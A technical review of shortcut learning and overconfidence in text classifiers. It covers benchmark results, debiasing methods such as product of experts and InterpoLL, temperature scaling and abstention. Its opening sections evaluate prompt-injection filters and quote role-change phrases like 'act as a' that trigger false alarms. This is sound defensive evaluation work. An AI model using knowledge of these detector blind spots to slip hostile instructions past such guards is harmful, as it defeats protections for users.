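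When Lek and colleagues ran NotInject on generative guard models, Qwen3Guard, WildGuard and Granite Guardian all raised more false alarms as the number of trigger words increased. LLaDA-Guard, a generative model that compares how probable the text is under each label instead of writing a verdict, raised none. Chat models fine-tuned to resist attacks can have the same weakness. Li et al. (2026) report that inserting a single trigger word increased these models' refusals of harmless requests by up to 50%.

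The effect also depends on the subject of the request. In *CAPTURE*, Kholkar and Ahuja (2025) added NotInject's trigger words to harmless requests in six fields, such as travel and Python programming. The table gives each system's lowest and highest false-alarm rate across the fields, in per cent. It omits two filters whose results look as if the labels had been swapped.

| System | Type | Lowest | Highest |
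|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | Encoder | 27.1 (Python) | 82.3 (travel) |
| PromptGuard | Encoder | 24.1 (Python) | 100 (four fields) |
| Deepset | Encoder | 16.9 (travel) | 100 (Python) |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Generative, prompted | 20.1 (shares) | 62.5 (Python) |
| GPT-4o | Generative, prompted | 2.6 (Python) | 13.2 (Covid) |

ProtectAI's filter did best on Python and worst on travel, while Deepset's did the reverse, so a developer cannot infer a filter's false-alarm rate in one field from its rate in another. GPT-4o did best overall, but it had generated the test prompts, which may have helped it.

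### Confident false alarms on real requests

A language model wrote the prompts in both sets to contain suspicious words, so they may not resemble what people ask. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) added 872 harmless prompts from three public collections, chosen because they mention subjects such as security or the instructions given to chat models. Authors wrote another 600 for the test. Shire and Kim trained three filters on about 27,000 other prompts and measured their false-alarm rates, in per cent. The encoder figures are averages over five training runs.

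| Harmless prompts | Linear model | DistilBERT | DeBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test prompts | 5.1 | 2.5 | 1.2 |
| Security-related, from public collections | 46.2 | 46.1 | 31.4 |
| Security-related, written for the test | 33.2 | 48.4 | 48.1 |

On the ordinary test set, DeBERTa had an F1 of 0.988 and an ECE of only 1.1%, but it made its mistakes on the security-related prompts with high confidence. In one training run, it gave 32.1% of these prompts at least a 90% probability of being an attack, and 62.8% at most a 10% probability. Only about 5% lay in between, so at least 86% of its false alarms had a confidence of 90% or more. Sending only uncertain cases to a human would therefore miss most of these false alarms.

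Raising the threshold does not solve the problem. Shire and Kim tried thresholds from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.002. Among those that kept DeBERTa's F1 at 0.95 or above, the lowest average false-alarm rate on the public prompts was 22.6%.

DeBERTa flagged 59% of the public prompts that contained phrases such as "act as a" or "pretend to be", compared with 25% of the others. Its false-alarm rate also varied by dataset, from 37% on LMSYS, a collection of conversations with chat models, to 5% on Dolly, a set of instructions with answers. One possible reason for the false alarms is that the harmless training prompts were all machine paraphrases, so the unedited wording of real users may have looked unusual. However, the low rate on Dolly suggests that unedited wording alone is not enough to trigger an alarm.

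DistilBERT produced few false alarms in some unfamiliar fields, with rates of at most 3% on medical text, financial text and computer code. Its false-alarm rate averaged 25% on judgments of the European Court of Human Rights, though it varied widely between runs.

The security-related prompts are deliberately difficult, so the 31% is not an estimate of how often the filter would go wrong in ordinary traffic. But even a rate of 1.2% is a problem when attacks are rare. Shire and Kim calculate that if one message in 1,000 is an attack, only 7% of DeBERTa's alarms would be correct.

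### Why a random split misses the cue

The high scores in all these cases came from randomly splitting one dataset into training and test data. Any cue is then about equally reliable in both parts, so the test score cannot distinguish a classifier that relies on the cue from one that has learned the task. Collecting more data in the same way does not solve this problem, because it only makes the two parts more alike.

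Careful model selection does not help if the validation data come from the same source as the training data. DistilBERT's F1 was 0.9995 on validation articles with the old subject headings, but fell to 0.259 on new headings. Splitting ISOT by date does not expose the cue either, because Reuters and the flagged websites kept their styles throughout the period. DistilBERT's F1 of 0.992 is a success for someone who only wants to sort later articles from the same publishers, but it is not evidence that the model can recognise a false story.

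A test for shortcut learning has to change the relationship between the cue and the label, for instance by using new publishers or harmless prompts with suspicious words. A poor result on a second dataset does not identify the cue, since length, subject, format and the meaning of the labels may all have changed too. Verma's subject-heading probe is better evidence of the cue than the failure on LIAR. Nobody can tell whether an article is true from its subject heading alone, so a perfect score must come from how the dataset was put together.

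## Which remedies reduce shortcuts and false confidence?

Developers who suspect a shortcut can change the training data or objective, and either change can teach the classifier a better rule. They usually correct overconfidence after training, which leaves the rule unchanged.

### Adding pairs that break the rule

McCoy and colleagues trained BERT to do well on HANS by adding 30,000 examples built from the same templates as the test. In *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics*, Min, McCoy and colleagues (2020) got much of the benefit with far fewer examples, generated automatically from MNLI sentences. Their most effective method uses an MNLI hypothesis, such as "This small collection contains 16 El Grecos", as the premise. It then swaps the subject and object to make a new hypothesis, "16 El Grecos contain this small collection", and labels the pair "neutral".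 Some of these labels are wrong, since "the buyer met the seller" does imply that the seller met the buyer, but the errors did not lower accuracy on MNLI.

Adding 1,215 pairs to the training data raised BERT's accuracy on the lexical-overlap non-entailments in HANS from 28% to 73%, while its MNLI accuracy stayed at 84%. On HANS pairs with subject and object swapped, accuracy reached 53% with 101 added pairs and 100% with 405, about 0.1% of the training data.

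BERT also improved on constructions that the program never produced, from 33% to 83% accuracy on relative clauses and from 41% to 89% on prepositional phrases. The swaps therefore seem to have trained BERT to use grammatical information it already had. But BERT got only 13% of the misleading passives right after training on swaps, and 1% after training on passive examples made for the purpose. It also became less accurate on the overlap pairs that really are entailments.

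### Counterfactual pairs, and why they can disappoint

Swapping subject and object only works against a rule that someone has already identified. Counterfactual examples are meant to be more general. A person makes a small edit to an example that changes its correct label, and both versions go into the training data. For example, a premise describing two children eating pizza next to a lady entails the hypothesis "The two children near the lady are eating something." Changing "eating" to "drinking" makes the hypothesis a contradiction. Across the pair, the other words appear equally often with both labels, so none of them can serve as a cue.

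Joshi and He (2021) point out in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* that counterfactual augmentation also removes good evidence. Changing "two" to "three" would reverse the label as well, but a model trained on the eating-and-drinking pair doesn't need the number to predict the label. In such data, a genuine feature that nobody edited is indistinguishable from a spurious one. They prove that, for a simple linear model, training on edits that cover too little of the genuine evidence gives a worse result than training on unedited examples.

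They then fine-tuned RoBERTa on 1,400 SNLI examples, half of which were edited versions of the other half, and compared it with a copy fine-tuned on 1,400 unedited examples. The table shows each model's accuracy (%) on three kinds of edited test pairs.

| Training data | Inserted words | Replaced words | Changed negation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs | 74.9 | 75.2 | 69.3 |
| Pairs with inserted words | 79.3 | 67.8 | 55.0 |
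| Pairs with replaced words | 68.6 | 79.7 | 66.0 |

Training on either kind of edit improved results on test pairs with the same kind of edit and worsened them on the others. RoBERTa scored 70.0% on MNLI when its training data contained all kinds of edits, and 73.8% when it was trained on ordinary SNLI pairs. BERT scored half a point higher with the edits than with ordinary pairs. A greater variety of edits helped, but counterfactual data beat ordinary data only when the training set had fewer than about 2,000 examples.

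The people who made the edits also had their own habits, and hypotheses with a negation were contradictions even more often in the counterfactual data than in the original. On MNLI pairs where the hypothesis has a negation but is not a contradiction, accuracy fell from 63.3% to 55.7%. *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020) likewise found that counterfactual data had no advantage over a similar amount of ordinary data and sometimes made models less robust on challenge examples. If editing an example takes a worker as long as writing a new one, there is little reason to pay for edits.

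Language models have since reduced the human work needed to edit examples. Román Jaimes had GPT-5 mini rewrite the premises of 14,631 SNLI pairs whose hypotheses contain telltale phrases such as "nobody is", and kept a rewrite only if every model on a panel of judges accepted it. Further training on these pairs and their originals raised ELECTRA-Small's consistency from 63.5% to 81.0%, but lowered its SNLI accuracy from 89.4% to 84.1%. Mixing in an equal number of ordinary pairs, newly sampled for each training pass, kept the gain and limited the loss to one percentage point. However, the test pairs came from the same process and target the same sort of phrase, so the result does not show whether the classifier relies less on other cues, such as word overlap.

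### Giving the cue to a helper model

Other methods keep the data and change the loss. In a product of experts, a weak helper model first learns the task from the cue alone, for example from the share of hypothesis words that occur in the premise. The developer then trains the main model together with the fixed helper. If the main model gives label $k$ a probability $p_k$ and the helper gives it $b_k$, the combined probability is

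$$p'_k = \frac{p_k\, b_k}{\sum_j p_j\, b_j}$$

The loss depends on $p'$, but only the main model changes. After training, the developer discards the helper.

The MNLI pairs with complete word overlap show how the helper absorbs the cue. There are 2,158 entailments among them and 261 exceptions, so a well-calibrated helper gives "entailment" 89.2%. The main model starts with one third for each label, which makes the combined probability equal to the helper's. Each entailment pushes the main model's "entailment" logit up by the missing 0.108, and each exception pushes it down by 0.892. The totals are

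$$2158 \times 0.108 \approx 233 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 261 \times 0.892 \approx 233$$

With the helper, the upward and downward pushes cancel, so using overlap does not help the main model. Without the helper, the upward push at the start would be 1,439 and the downward push 87.

This balance depends on the helper's calibration. If the helper gave "entailment" a probability of 99% on these pairs, the exceptions would influence training much more than the entailments. A main model that could detect only overlap would then learn to treat overlap as evidence against entailment, giving "entailment" a probability of just 4%.

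Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainty Calibration for Ensemble-Based Debiasing Methods*, found that the helpers in common use were poorly calibrated. A product of experts raised BERT's HANS accuracy from 61.2% to 68.1%, and calibrating the helper first raised it to 70.7%. MNLI accuracy fell from 84.2% to 82.8% with the product of experts, but was 84.1% with calibration. The extra gain on HANS is no larger than the usual spread between runs, but accuracy on a fact-checking test followed the same pattern, rising from 56.5% to 62.0% with the product of experts and to 65.9% with calibration.

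The developer has to name the cue to build such a helper. Alternatively, the developer can use a deliberately weak copy of the main model, trained on a small part of the data, in the hope that it will learn the easiest shortcuts. This gave 69.0% on HANS, about the same as the purpose-built helper, but MNLI accuracy fell to 80.7%.

*Mind the Trade-off* (Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych, 2020) explains that accuracy on familiar data drops because the main model gets very little training signal from pairs the helper already solves, which amounts to training on less data. Adding the helper back after training restores the MNLI accuracy but also brings back the failures on HANS.

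On question pairs, a product of experts mostly exchanged one kind of error for another. BERT trained on the Quora pairs correctly classified only 9.8% of the PAWS pairs that use the same words but differ in meaning. The product of experts raised this to 49.9%, but accuracy on PAWS pairs with the same meaning fell from 96.9% to 71.0%.

### Giving rare examples more weight

Group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation) divides the training examples into groups, such as high-overlap entailments and high-overlap non-entailments. Instead of the average loss, training minimises the loss of whichever group $g$ is currently doing worst:

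$$\min_\theta \max_g L_g(\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters. A group of 261 exceptions can then matter as much as a group of 2,158 entailments, but someone must know the cue before they can form the groups.

JTT ("just train twice") finds the hard examples automatically. A first model trains normally, and a second trains on the same data with extra weight on the examples the first got wrong. Its designers still used group labels in the validation data to choose the settings, which may be why researchers disagree on whether using JTT requires knowing the cue. Mislabelled examples are also a problem, because the first model gets many of them wrong and they then receive extra weight.

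Last-layer retraining, also known as deep feature reweighting, takes the least compute of these remedies. The developer fine-tunes a classifier as usual, freezes the encoder, and refits only the final linear layer on data with groups of equal size. In a three-label classifier built on BERT-base, that layer has 2,307 parameters. The method can work only if the encoder's vectors already contain the information needed for a better rule.

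Korakakis, Vlachos and Weller (2025), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with InterpoLated Learning*, propose a method called InterpoLL, which changes the vectors themselves. A very small BERT model first learns the task, and the training examples it gets wrong count as the minority. The main model then trains on all the data. Whenever it meets a majority example $i$, the program picks a random minority example $j$ with the same label and mixes their summary vectors:

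$$z_i = (1-\lambda)\,h_i + \lambda\,h_j$$

The software draws $\lambda$ at random between 0 and 0.5 each time, so the majority example always gets the larger weight. If example $i$ is an entailment with high overlap and $j$ is one with low overlap, the mixture is still labeled an entailment. But its overlap signal is weaker, so the model has to rely more on what the two examples share.

The table shows their results for BERT-base, with accuracy in per cent and training time on MNLI in hours. They don't report a training time for group DRO.

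| Method | Must someone know the cue? | MNLI | HANS | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | – | 84.9 | 62.4 | 4 |
| Product of experts | Yes, unless the helper is a weak general model | 83.8 | 69.7 | 6 |
| JTT | Only to choose settings | 84.1 | 71.8 | 8 |
| Last-layer retraining | Yes | 84.4 | 72.3 | 4 |
| Group DRO | Yes | 84.3 | 72.5 | – |
| InterpoLL | No | 84.6 | 75.6 | 5 |

InterpoLL has the best HANS score and takes little compute. Reversing the mixture, so that minority examples take on majority features, lowered HANS accuracy, which supports the explanation of why InterpoLL works.

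These gains look smaller beside other teams' baselines. Bhargava and colleagues got 69.0% on HANS by fine-tuning BERT-base with their own program, without a remedy. Their RoBERTa-large scored 80.0% or 82.1%, depending on the fine-tuning program. For the same model, Korakakis and colleagues report 74.7% with ordinary fine-tuning and 80.1% with InterpoLL. Better ordinary training may therefore provide part of the gain that a remedy shows over a weak baseline.

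One of the InterpoLL robustness tests also looks questionable. With 5% of the training labels deliberately made wrong, ordinary fine-tuning reached only 41.8% accuracy on MNLI, while InterpoLL reached 64.8%. So few wrong labels rarely reduce accuracy that much. In Khan and Misri's experiment, a classifier trained with about 40% of its labels randomly wrong still classified 78.1% of its test messages correctly.

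Korakakis and colleagues also measured how easily a simple probe could read word overlap from the encoder's vectors. After product-of-experts training or JTT, overlap was easier to read than after ordinary fine-tuning, although both methods had raised HANS accuracy. These models still represented overlap but relied on it less. After InterpoLL, overlap was slightly harder to read than after ordinary fine-tuning, but the difference was smaller than the margin of error.

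### Finding a cue that nobody has named

Firms that build a new classifier seldom have a list of its shortcuts. UNMASK, an automated procedure from Ravuru and Srivastava, is meant to supply one. A language model proposes surface patterns, each written as a short computer test, and the procedure uses rewritten examples to find which patterns the classifier uses. To avoid unnecessary rewrites, the program first checks real examples where a pattern is present but its usual label is wrong. If the classifier doesn't choose that label more often on these examples than when the pattern is absent, the program drops the pattern.

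Each surviving pattern is a test that the program can run on the whole training set to form the groups that other remedies need. An NLI pattern gives six groups, since it can be present or absent with each of the three labels. Ravuru and Srivastava used these groups to add weights to a product of experts. BERT's HANS accuracy rose from 52.4% to 65.0%, though its results varied by several points between runs, and RoBERTa's rose from 74.5% to 78.6%. BERT lost at most 1.2 points on MNLI. On ANLI, an inference test designed to defeat common shortcuts, BERT with an ordinary product of experts still scored between 22.9% and 29.9%, below the 33% expected from guessing.

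UNMASK was also applied to CivilComments, a collection of online comments labelled as toxic or not. The usual measure for this dataset is the lowest accuracy over 16 groups, one for each pairing of a label with one of eight identities that a comment may mention. The program found patterns for six of the eight identities on its own and missed "male" and "female". Last-layer retraining on the resulting groups raised BERT's lowest accuracy from 59.0% to 71.8%, compared with a published 70.1% for hand-labelled groups. Overall accuracy fell from 92.6% to 91.0%.

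The best remedy depends on the task. Last-layer retraining worked best for classifying comments, but on natural language inference it lowered BERT's MNLI score by 3.4 points without making the model more robust. This result conflicts with the 72.3% on HANS in the table above, possibly because the two teams formed their groups differently. Retraining probably works better on comments because a new final layer can give less weight to an identity word, whereas HANS requires grammatical information that a frozen summary vector may not contain.

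UNMASK can find only cues that someone could write as a short test, so it misses cues such as a topic or a news agency's style. It would probably have caught the "(Reuters)" tag in the misinformation data but not the style that remained after Verma removed the tag. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) proposes GRASP, which needs no labels for the cue and removes the spurious contribution by projecting the training gradients. On three datasets, GRASP balanced removing bias and keeping task performance better than earlier methods did.

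### Temperature scaling

The usual correction for overconfidence has a single adjustable number. Temperature scaling, which Guo and colleagues recommended in their 2017 paper on calibration, divides every logit by a temperature $T$ before the softmax:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

With logits of 4, 0 and 0, the ordinary softmax gives the first label 0.965. At a temperature of 2 the logits become 2, 0 and 0, and the probability falls to

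$$\frac{e^2}{e^2+1+1} = 0.787$$

The first logit is still the largest, so the label stays the same. This holds for every text and every positive temperature, so temperature scaling cannot change accuracy. A temperature below 1 raises confidence instead.

The developer chooses $T$ by finding the value that gives the lowest cross-entropy loss on labelled validation data not used in training. If the classifier gives every text one logit of 4 and two of 0 and is right 90% of the time, the best temperature is 1.38, which lowers the confidence to 90%. Fitting $T$ takes seconds, needs no access to the encoder, and is unlikely to overfit because there is only one number to choose. Temperature scaling can be very effective on familiar data, as it was for Chen and colleagues' MNLI classifier.

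### Why the temperature can be wrong on new data

The temperature of 1.38 in this example is correct only while the classifier is right 90% of the time. If accuracy falls to 60% on new texts with the same logits, the confidence stays at 90%. The correct temperature would then be 3.64, but the developer cannot calculate it without labels from the new data. There may be no good temperature for a stream that mixes familiar and unfamiliar texts, since a value high enough for the unfamiliar ones makes the classifier underconfident on the rest.

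Temperature scaling sometimes cannot correct the overconfidence that a shortcut causes. The customer-service classifier that looked only for "subscription" had 90% confidence and 90% accuracy on old messages, so a temperature fitted to them would be 1, which leaves confidence unchanged. On new messages, the classifier was right 30% of the time. With two labels, even an infinite temperature would only lower its confidence to 50%, which is still 20 points too high.

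*When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) sets out the conditions under which a developer can correct for a change in the data without new labels. If the mix of texts has changed but the same text would still get the same label, the developer can give more weight to old examples that resemble the new ones. This requires old data that include every kind of text found in the new data. Separate methods handle a change in how common each label is, but they also don't help with new texts that have no counterpart in the old data.

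*Baszta* (2026) shows how much labels from the new data can matter. It describes a Polish safety classifier that estimates a separate probability for each of several kinds of harm. On an unfamiliar test set, its average F1 was 0.178 with a threshold of 0.5. Two calibration methods fitted on familiar data raised this only to about 0.22. Separate thresholds for each category, fitted on the unfamiliar set, raised it to 0.603, but that figure is optimistic because the thresholds were fitted and tested on the same texts.

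The test of a later version used separate parts of the unfamiliar set for tuning and testing. F1 was again 0.603 before temperature scaling and 0.699 after it. Thresholds alone could in principle have reached the same F1, because temperature scaling does not change the order of the texts within a category. The extra gain probably comes from how the threshold search worked, though the paper presents the result as evidence that temperature scaling transfers to new data.

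Once a developer has labelled new texts, retraining on them may be better than using them for recalibration. *Cross-Platform Generalisation Failure in Mental Health Natural Language Processing* (2026) used 625 labelled posts from Reddit and 286 from Twitter to recalibrate classifiers of mental-health posts by temperature scaling. Retraining on labelled posts from the new platform improved the predictions much more than recalibration did, and the paper recommends temperature scaling where retraining would take too much computing power.

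### Ensembles

An ensemble averages the probabilities from several classifiers trained separately on the same task. If one classifier gives "billing" 95% and another gives "technical support" 95%, the average is about 50% for each. Averaging therefore lowers confidence on the texts where the classifiers disagree, while a temperature divides every text's logits by the same number. Yaniv Ovadia and colleagues found in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019) that ensembles generally stayed better calibrated than other methods as the data became less like the training set, while a temperature fitted on familiar data lost much of its benefit.

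Averaging helps only when the copies make different mistakes. The 100 copies of BERT fine-tuned on MNLI were not an ensemble, but they differed widely on HANS examples that swap subject and object, so an average of their predictions would probably have reflected some uncertainty. They all failed on reversed passives, where an ensemble would almost always have given the wrong label. Five copies also take five times as much compute to train and run.

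### Detecting unfamiliar texts

The softmax discards the overall level of the logits, so logits of −3 and −6 give the same probabilities as 6 and 3. A detector can use that level through the energy score, here taken as the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials. The score is −2.95 for the first pair and 6.05 for the second, so a threshold would separate them. It takes very little computation, but ordinary fine-tuning does not control it. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the loss unchanged, so the loss does not ensure that strange texts get low logits.

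Another kind of detector measures how far a text's summary vector $h$ lies from those of the training texts. A common choice is the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest label:

$$d(h) = \min_k\,(h-\mu_k)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu_k)$$

Here $\mu_k$ is the average vector of the training texts with label $k$, and $\Sigma$ describes how the vectors spread around these averages. A vector far beyond the "billing" examples gets a large distance, even though the softmax gives it very high confidence.

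Such a detector looks for unusual texts, so it could flag a request to delete personal data when the only labels are "billing" and "technical support". It is less likely to catch shortcut errors on ordinary texts, such as "My subscription page won't load". The words are familiar, and if the encoder has learned the shortcut, the message's vector probably lies close to those of genuine billing messages.

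### Declining to answer

A developer can also let the classifier abstain when its confidence is low and pass the text to a person. Raising the confidence threshold lowers coverage, the share of texts that get an automatic answer, and should raise accuracy on those texts. The table compares Hossain and colleagues' results for BERT-base on familiar and misleading data at a threshold of 90%. All values are percentages, and the last column is calculated from their other figures.

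| Test data | Coverage | Accuracy without abstaining | Accuracy of accepted answers | Accuracy of withheld answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI, familiar genres | 38.6 | 71.6 | 88.2 | 61.2 |
| HANS | 22.1 | 48.1 | 48.3 | 48.0 |

On MNLI, withholding about three fifths of the answers cut the error rate from 28.4% to 11.8%. On HANS, the same threshold withheld nearly four fifths of the answers but barely reduced the error rate.

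A separate model can sometimes be better than a threshold on a system's own probabilities for deciding when the system should abstain. In *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift* (2020), Amita Kamath, Robin Jia and Percy Liang trained a model to predict a question-answering system's mistakes, using questions from the same source as the system's training data and some from another source. They tested it on a mix of questions from the original source and from new ones. With this model, the system could answer 56% of the questions at 80% accuracy, compared with 48% using the threshold.

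### Does curing one failure cure the other?

Temperature scaling cannot fix a shortcut because it never changes the predicted label. But removing a shortcut can improve calibration. When Matton and colleagues averaged over the possible user opinions, the models that graded math solutions became more accurate and much better calibrated on the reversed test.

Utama and colleagues designed a method called confidence regularisation to address both failures at once. They first fine-tune a copy of BERT, the teacher, in the ordinary way. A helper that sees only the cue then gives the correct label of each example a probability $\beta$. The main model learns from the teacher's probabilities $\hat p$ after this adjustment:

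$$s_k = \frac{\hat p_k^{\,1-\beta}}{\sum_j \hat p_j^{\,1-\beta}}$$

Suppose the teacher gives a high-overlap pair 94% for "entailment" and 3% for each other label. If the helper gives "entailment" 89%, the main model's target for that label drops from 94% to 42%. "Entailment" is still the most likely label, so the pair remains useful for training, but being very sure no longer lowers the model's loss. When the cue points to the wrong label, $\beta$ is small and the teacher's probabilities hardly change.

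The table gives their results for BERT-base as percentages. The learned mixin is a variant of the product of experts in which the main model learns how much weight to give the helper on each example.

| Method | HANS accuracy | ECE, familiar MNLI genres | ECE, new MNLI genres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 61.1 | 9.0 | 8.5 |
| Learned mixin | 64.9 | 9.9 | 9.5 |
| Product of experts | 69.2 | 7.7 | 7.6 |
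| Confidence regularisation | 69.1 | 5.4 | 5.6 |

Confidence regularisation improved both HANS accuracy and calibration, while MNLI accuracy stayed at 84.3%. The learned mixin made BERT more accurate on HANS but less well calibrated on MNLI, so reducing a shortcut does not always improve calibration. The softer targets used in confidence regularisation directly discourage high confidence, and they may have lowered ECE more than the weaker shortcut did. Training on the teacher's unadjusted probabilities already raised HANS accuracy to 64.4%, but the ECE of that version was not reported.

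All these ECE figures come from MNLI, where the cue still predicts the label. For HANS, Utama and colleagues show only how confidence was distributed on one group of non-entailments. Confidence there was lower than before, and the remaining high-confidence answers were more often right. The method did less well on the Quora questions because the helper alone could solve almost 80% of the training pairs. Most of the adjusted targets were therefore close to 50% for each label, which left the main model little to learn from.

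Later evidence from reward models is consistent with this but narrower. Fein and colleagues removed the internal direction behind the models' preference for answers that sound certain. Calibration, measured as a rank correlation, improved significantly in three of the five models and doubled in one of them. That preference was about confidence, so removing an unrelated cue such as length might not have the same effect.

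Removing a shortcut also changes which data are suitable for fitting a temperature. After product-of-experts training, the main model's probabilities are meant for data in which the cue doesn't predict the label. On MNLI, they can therefore be too low for pairs where word overlap predicts the right label, and a temperature fitted on MNLI would tend to raise them. The developer would do better to fit the temperature on labelled examples in which the cue doesn't predict the label.

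## Do chat models and decision models do better?

A fair comparison requires all three kinds of model to label the same texts. *Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification* (Piccolo, De Nicolò and colleagues, 2026) compares them this way on 12,633 social-media posts from ten datasets in five languages. Each system had to label the posts as joy, sadness, anger or fear.

Three of the systems were decision models: Jev, OpenAI Decisions (which runs on GPT-6 Luna) and Strands Decider 2B, an open model built on a small Qwen model. Two were general language models, GPT-6 Luna itself and Qwen3.5-2B. The team did not train any of these five on the ten datasets. The other two systems, tabularisai and XLM-EMO, were encoders related to RoBERTa that already specialised in emotions. The team fine-tuned a separate copy of each encoder on each dataset and tested every copy on all the datasets.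 XLM-EMO's figures cover only eight datasets because its earlier training had included data from the other two.

The table gives macro-F1 scores. The last two columns show the datasets with the largest differences.

| System | All ten datasets | Eight datasets | GoEmotions | BRIGHTER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.708 | 0.679 | 0.598 | 0.845 |
| OpenAI Decisions | 0.707 | 0.681 | 0.573 | 0.839 |
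| GPT-6 Luna | 0.706 | 0.680 | 0.563 | 0.854 |
| Strands Decider 2B | 0.669 | 0.633 | 0.651 | 0.757 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 0.571 | 0.533 | 0.588 | 0.480 |
| tabularisai, fine-tuned on the same dataset | 0.717 | 0.694 | 0.778 | 0.712 |
| XLM-EMO, fine-tuned on the same dataset | – | 0.690 | 0.770 | 0.696 |
| tabularisai, fine-tuned on another dataset | 0.553 | 0.536 | 0.517 | 0.560 |
| XLM-EMO, fine-tuned on another dataset | – | 0.596 | 0.606 | 0.588 |

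On average, Jev, OpenAI Decisions and GPT-6 Luna scored about one point (0.01) below an encoder fine-tuned on the dataset it was tested on. That difference could be due to chance, but the test sets are too small to rule out a deficit of four or five points. When the encoders were fine-tuned on a different dataset, the three systems beat tabularisai by about 15 points and XLM-EMO by about 8, though the lead over XLM-EMO may not hold on new datasets. Someone with no labelled data could also use the public version of XLM-EMO without further fine-tuning. It scored 0.616, about six points behind the three systems and slightly better than after fine-tuning on a different dataset.

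These averages combine large differences in both directions. The encoders won by 17 to 22 points on GoEmotions, which has 24,802 training texts, and lost by 13 to 16 on BRIGHTER, which has 1,388. On GoEmotions, "joy" combines many finer labels for positive feelings, and Jev labelled 306 of the 2,034 "joy" texts as anger, compared with 126 for tabularisai. A fine-tuned encoder can learn this convention from the labels, while a system that hasn't been trained on them has only the word's ordinary meaning and a short description. That would explain the result, though Piccolo and colleagues cannot separate it from the effect of having more training data. A firm with its own definition of "joy" would want its classifier to learn that definition, but the classifier would then make errors on data labelled with a different one.

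### What the fixed list of answers adds

OpenAI Decisions and GPT-6 Luna run on the same underlying model, but OpenAI Decisions picks from a fixed list of labels, whereas GPT-6 Luna can write anything. Comparing them therefore comes close to isolating the effect of the answer format. Their scores were equivalent to within one point, so the fixed list did not make the labels more accurate. It also prevented very few invalid answers, since only 9 of GPT-6 Luna's 50,532 answers failed to name exactly one of the four emotions. The fixed list did make the answers about five times faster.

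Strands Decider 2B beat Qwen3.5-2B by almost ten points, although both come from the same base model. To test whether the answer format caused the gap, the team had Qwen3.5-2B choose by comparing the probabilities it gave to the four label names instead of generating an answer. Its score hardly changed, so Strands Decider's advantage must have come from its training, which included learning to reproduce the outputs of a larger Qwen model.

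The team also varied the order of the options, which should not affect the answer. Qwen3.5-2B picked the first option in about 36% of cases instead of the expected 25%, and comparing label probabilities did not remove this preference. The decision models and GPT-6 Luna all picked each position within 1.4 percentage points of the expected rate.

### Noisy text

Real messages also contain spelling mistakes and transcription errors. In *Beyond Clean Text*, Sijan, Rifat and colleagues (2026) compared fine-tuned encoders with fine-tuned generative models on Bangla news. Unlike in ordinary text classification, the model must find the word that signals an event and assign it one of 40 event types. They tested the models on clean sentences, automatic transcripts of news videos, and the clean sentences with simulated typing errors in 10% to 40% of words. The table gives macro-F1 multiplied by 100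 for models trained only on clean text.

| Model | Clean text | Transcripts | Typing errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| XLM-R Large (encoder) | 70.6 | 56.9 | 61.4 |
| BanglaBERT Large (encoder) | 68.9 | 58.3 | 50.3 |
| Gemma 3 4B (generative) | 60.6 | 59.5 | 53.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (generative) | 57.6 | 55.2 | 54.6 |

Averaged over the two kinds of noise, the encoders lost 11 to 15 points, while these two generative models lost 3 to 4. But XLM-R Large scored so much higher without noise that it still had the highest average on noisy text, 59.2 against 56.6 for Gemma. The scoring may favour encoders, since a generative model gets no credit if it identifies the right event but copies the word with a different ending.

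Adding labelled transcripts to the training data raised XLM-R Large's score on transcripts to 69.3 and Llama's to 66.4. For this kind of noise, suitable training data mattered more than the choice between an encoder and a generative model.

### The same planted cues for BERT and Llama

Unlike random noise, a spurious cue favours a particular label. In the misinformation experiment by Wan and colleagues, planted cues ruined the performance of the encoders but not of the prompted chat models, which had never seen the altered training data. In *Navigating the Shortcut Maze*, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2024) made a fairer comparison by fine-tuning both BERT and three Llama models on data with the same cues.

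They planted seven kinds of cue in restaurant and other business reviews, emotional comments and beer reviews. One cue was the word "honestly", inserted into all five-star reviews, 75% of four-star reviews, and so on down to none of the one-star reviews. Other cues included formal or casual wording, the style of Shakespeare or Hemingway, and whether a beer review also mentioned the aroma. One test set kept the training pattern and another reversed it. The table gives macro-F1 multiplied by 100, averaged from the published results for all twelve combinations of cue and dataset.

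| Model | Cue as in training | Cue reversed |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 73.1 | 40.4 |
| Llama 2 7B | 64.8 | 53.5 |
| Llama 2 13B | 63.6 | 47.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 67.1 | 52.0 |
| A2R (robust method) | 53.4 | 35.8 |
| CR (robust method) | 56.3 | 36.6 |
| AFR (robust method) | 72.2 | 40.0 |

Overall, BERT scored highest when the cue predicted the label and lost the most when the cue was reversed. The Llama models did better on the reversed tests, but their advantage depended on the cue. When the cue for emotion was the author's style, they scored between 16 and 26 on the reversed test, compared with 19 for BERT. When the cue was the word "honestly" in business reviews, Llama 2 13B fell from 72 to 16, a larger drop than BERT's. Larger models were not reliably more robust, since the 13-billion-parameter model did worse on average than the 7-billion-parameter one.

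A2R and CR try to base the label only on the relevant part of a text, while AFR retrains BERT's last layer with more weight on examples the first model handled badly. Zhou and colleagues report that A2R, CR and AFR had smaller drops than BERT in 9, 11 and 6 of the twelve cases, respectively. On average, however, none of the methods beat plain BERT on the reversed tests, and A2R and CR dropped less mainly because they scored much lower to begin with.

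### Shortcuts from pre-training

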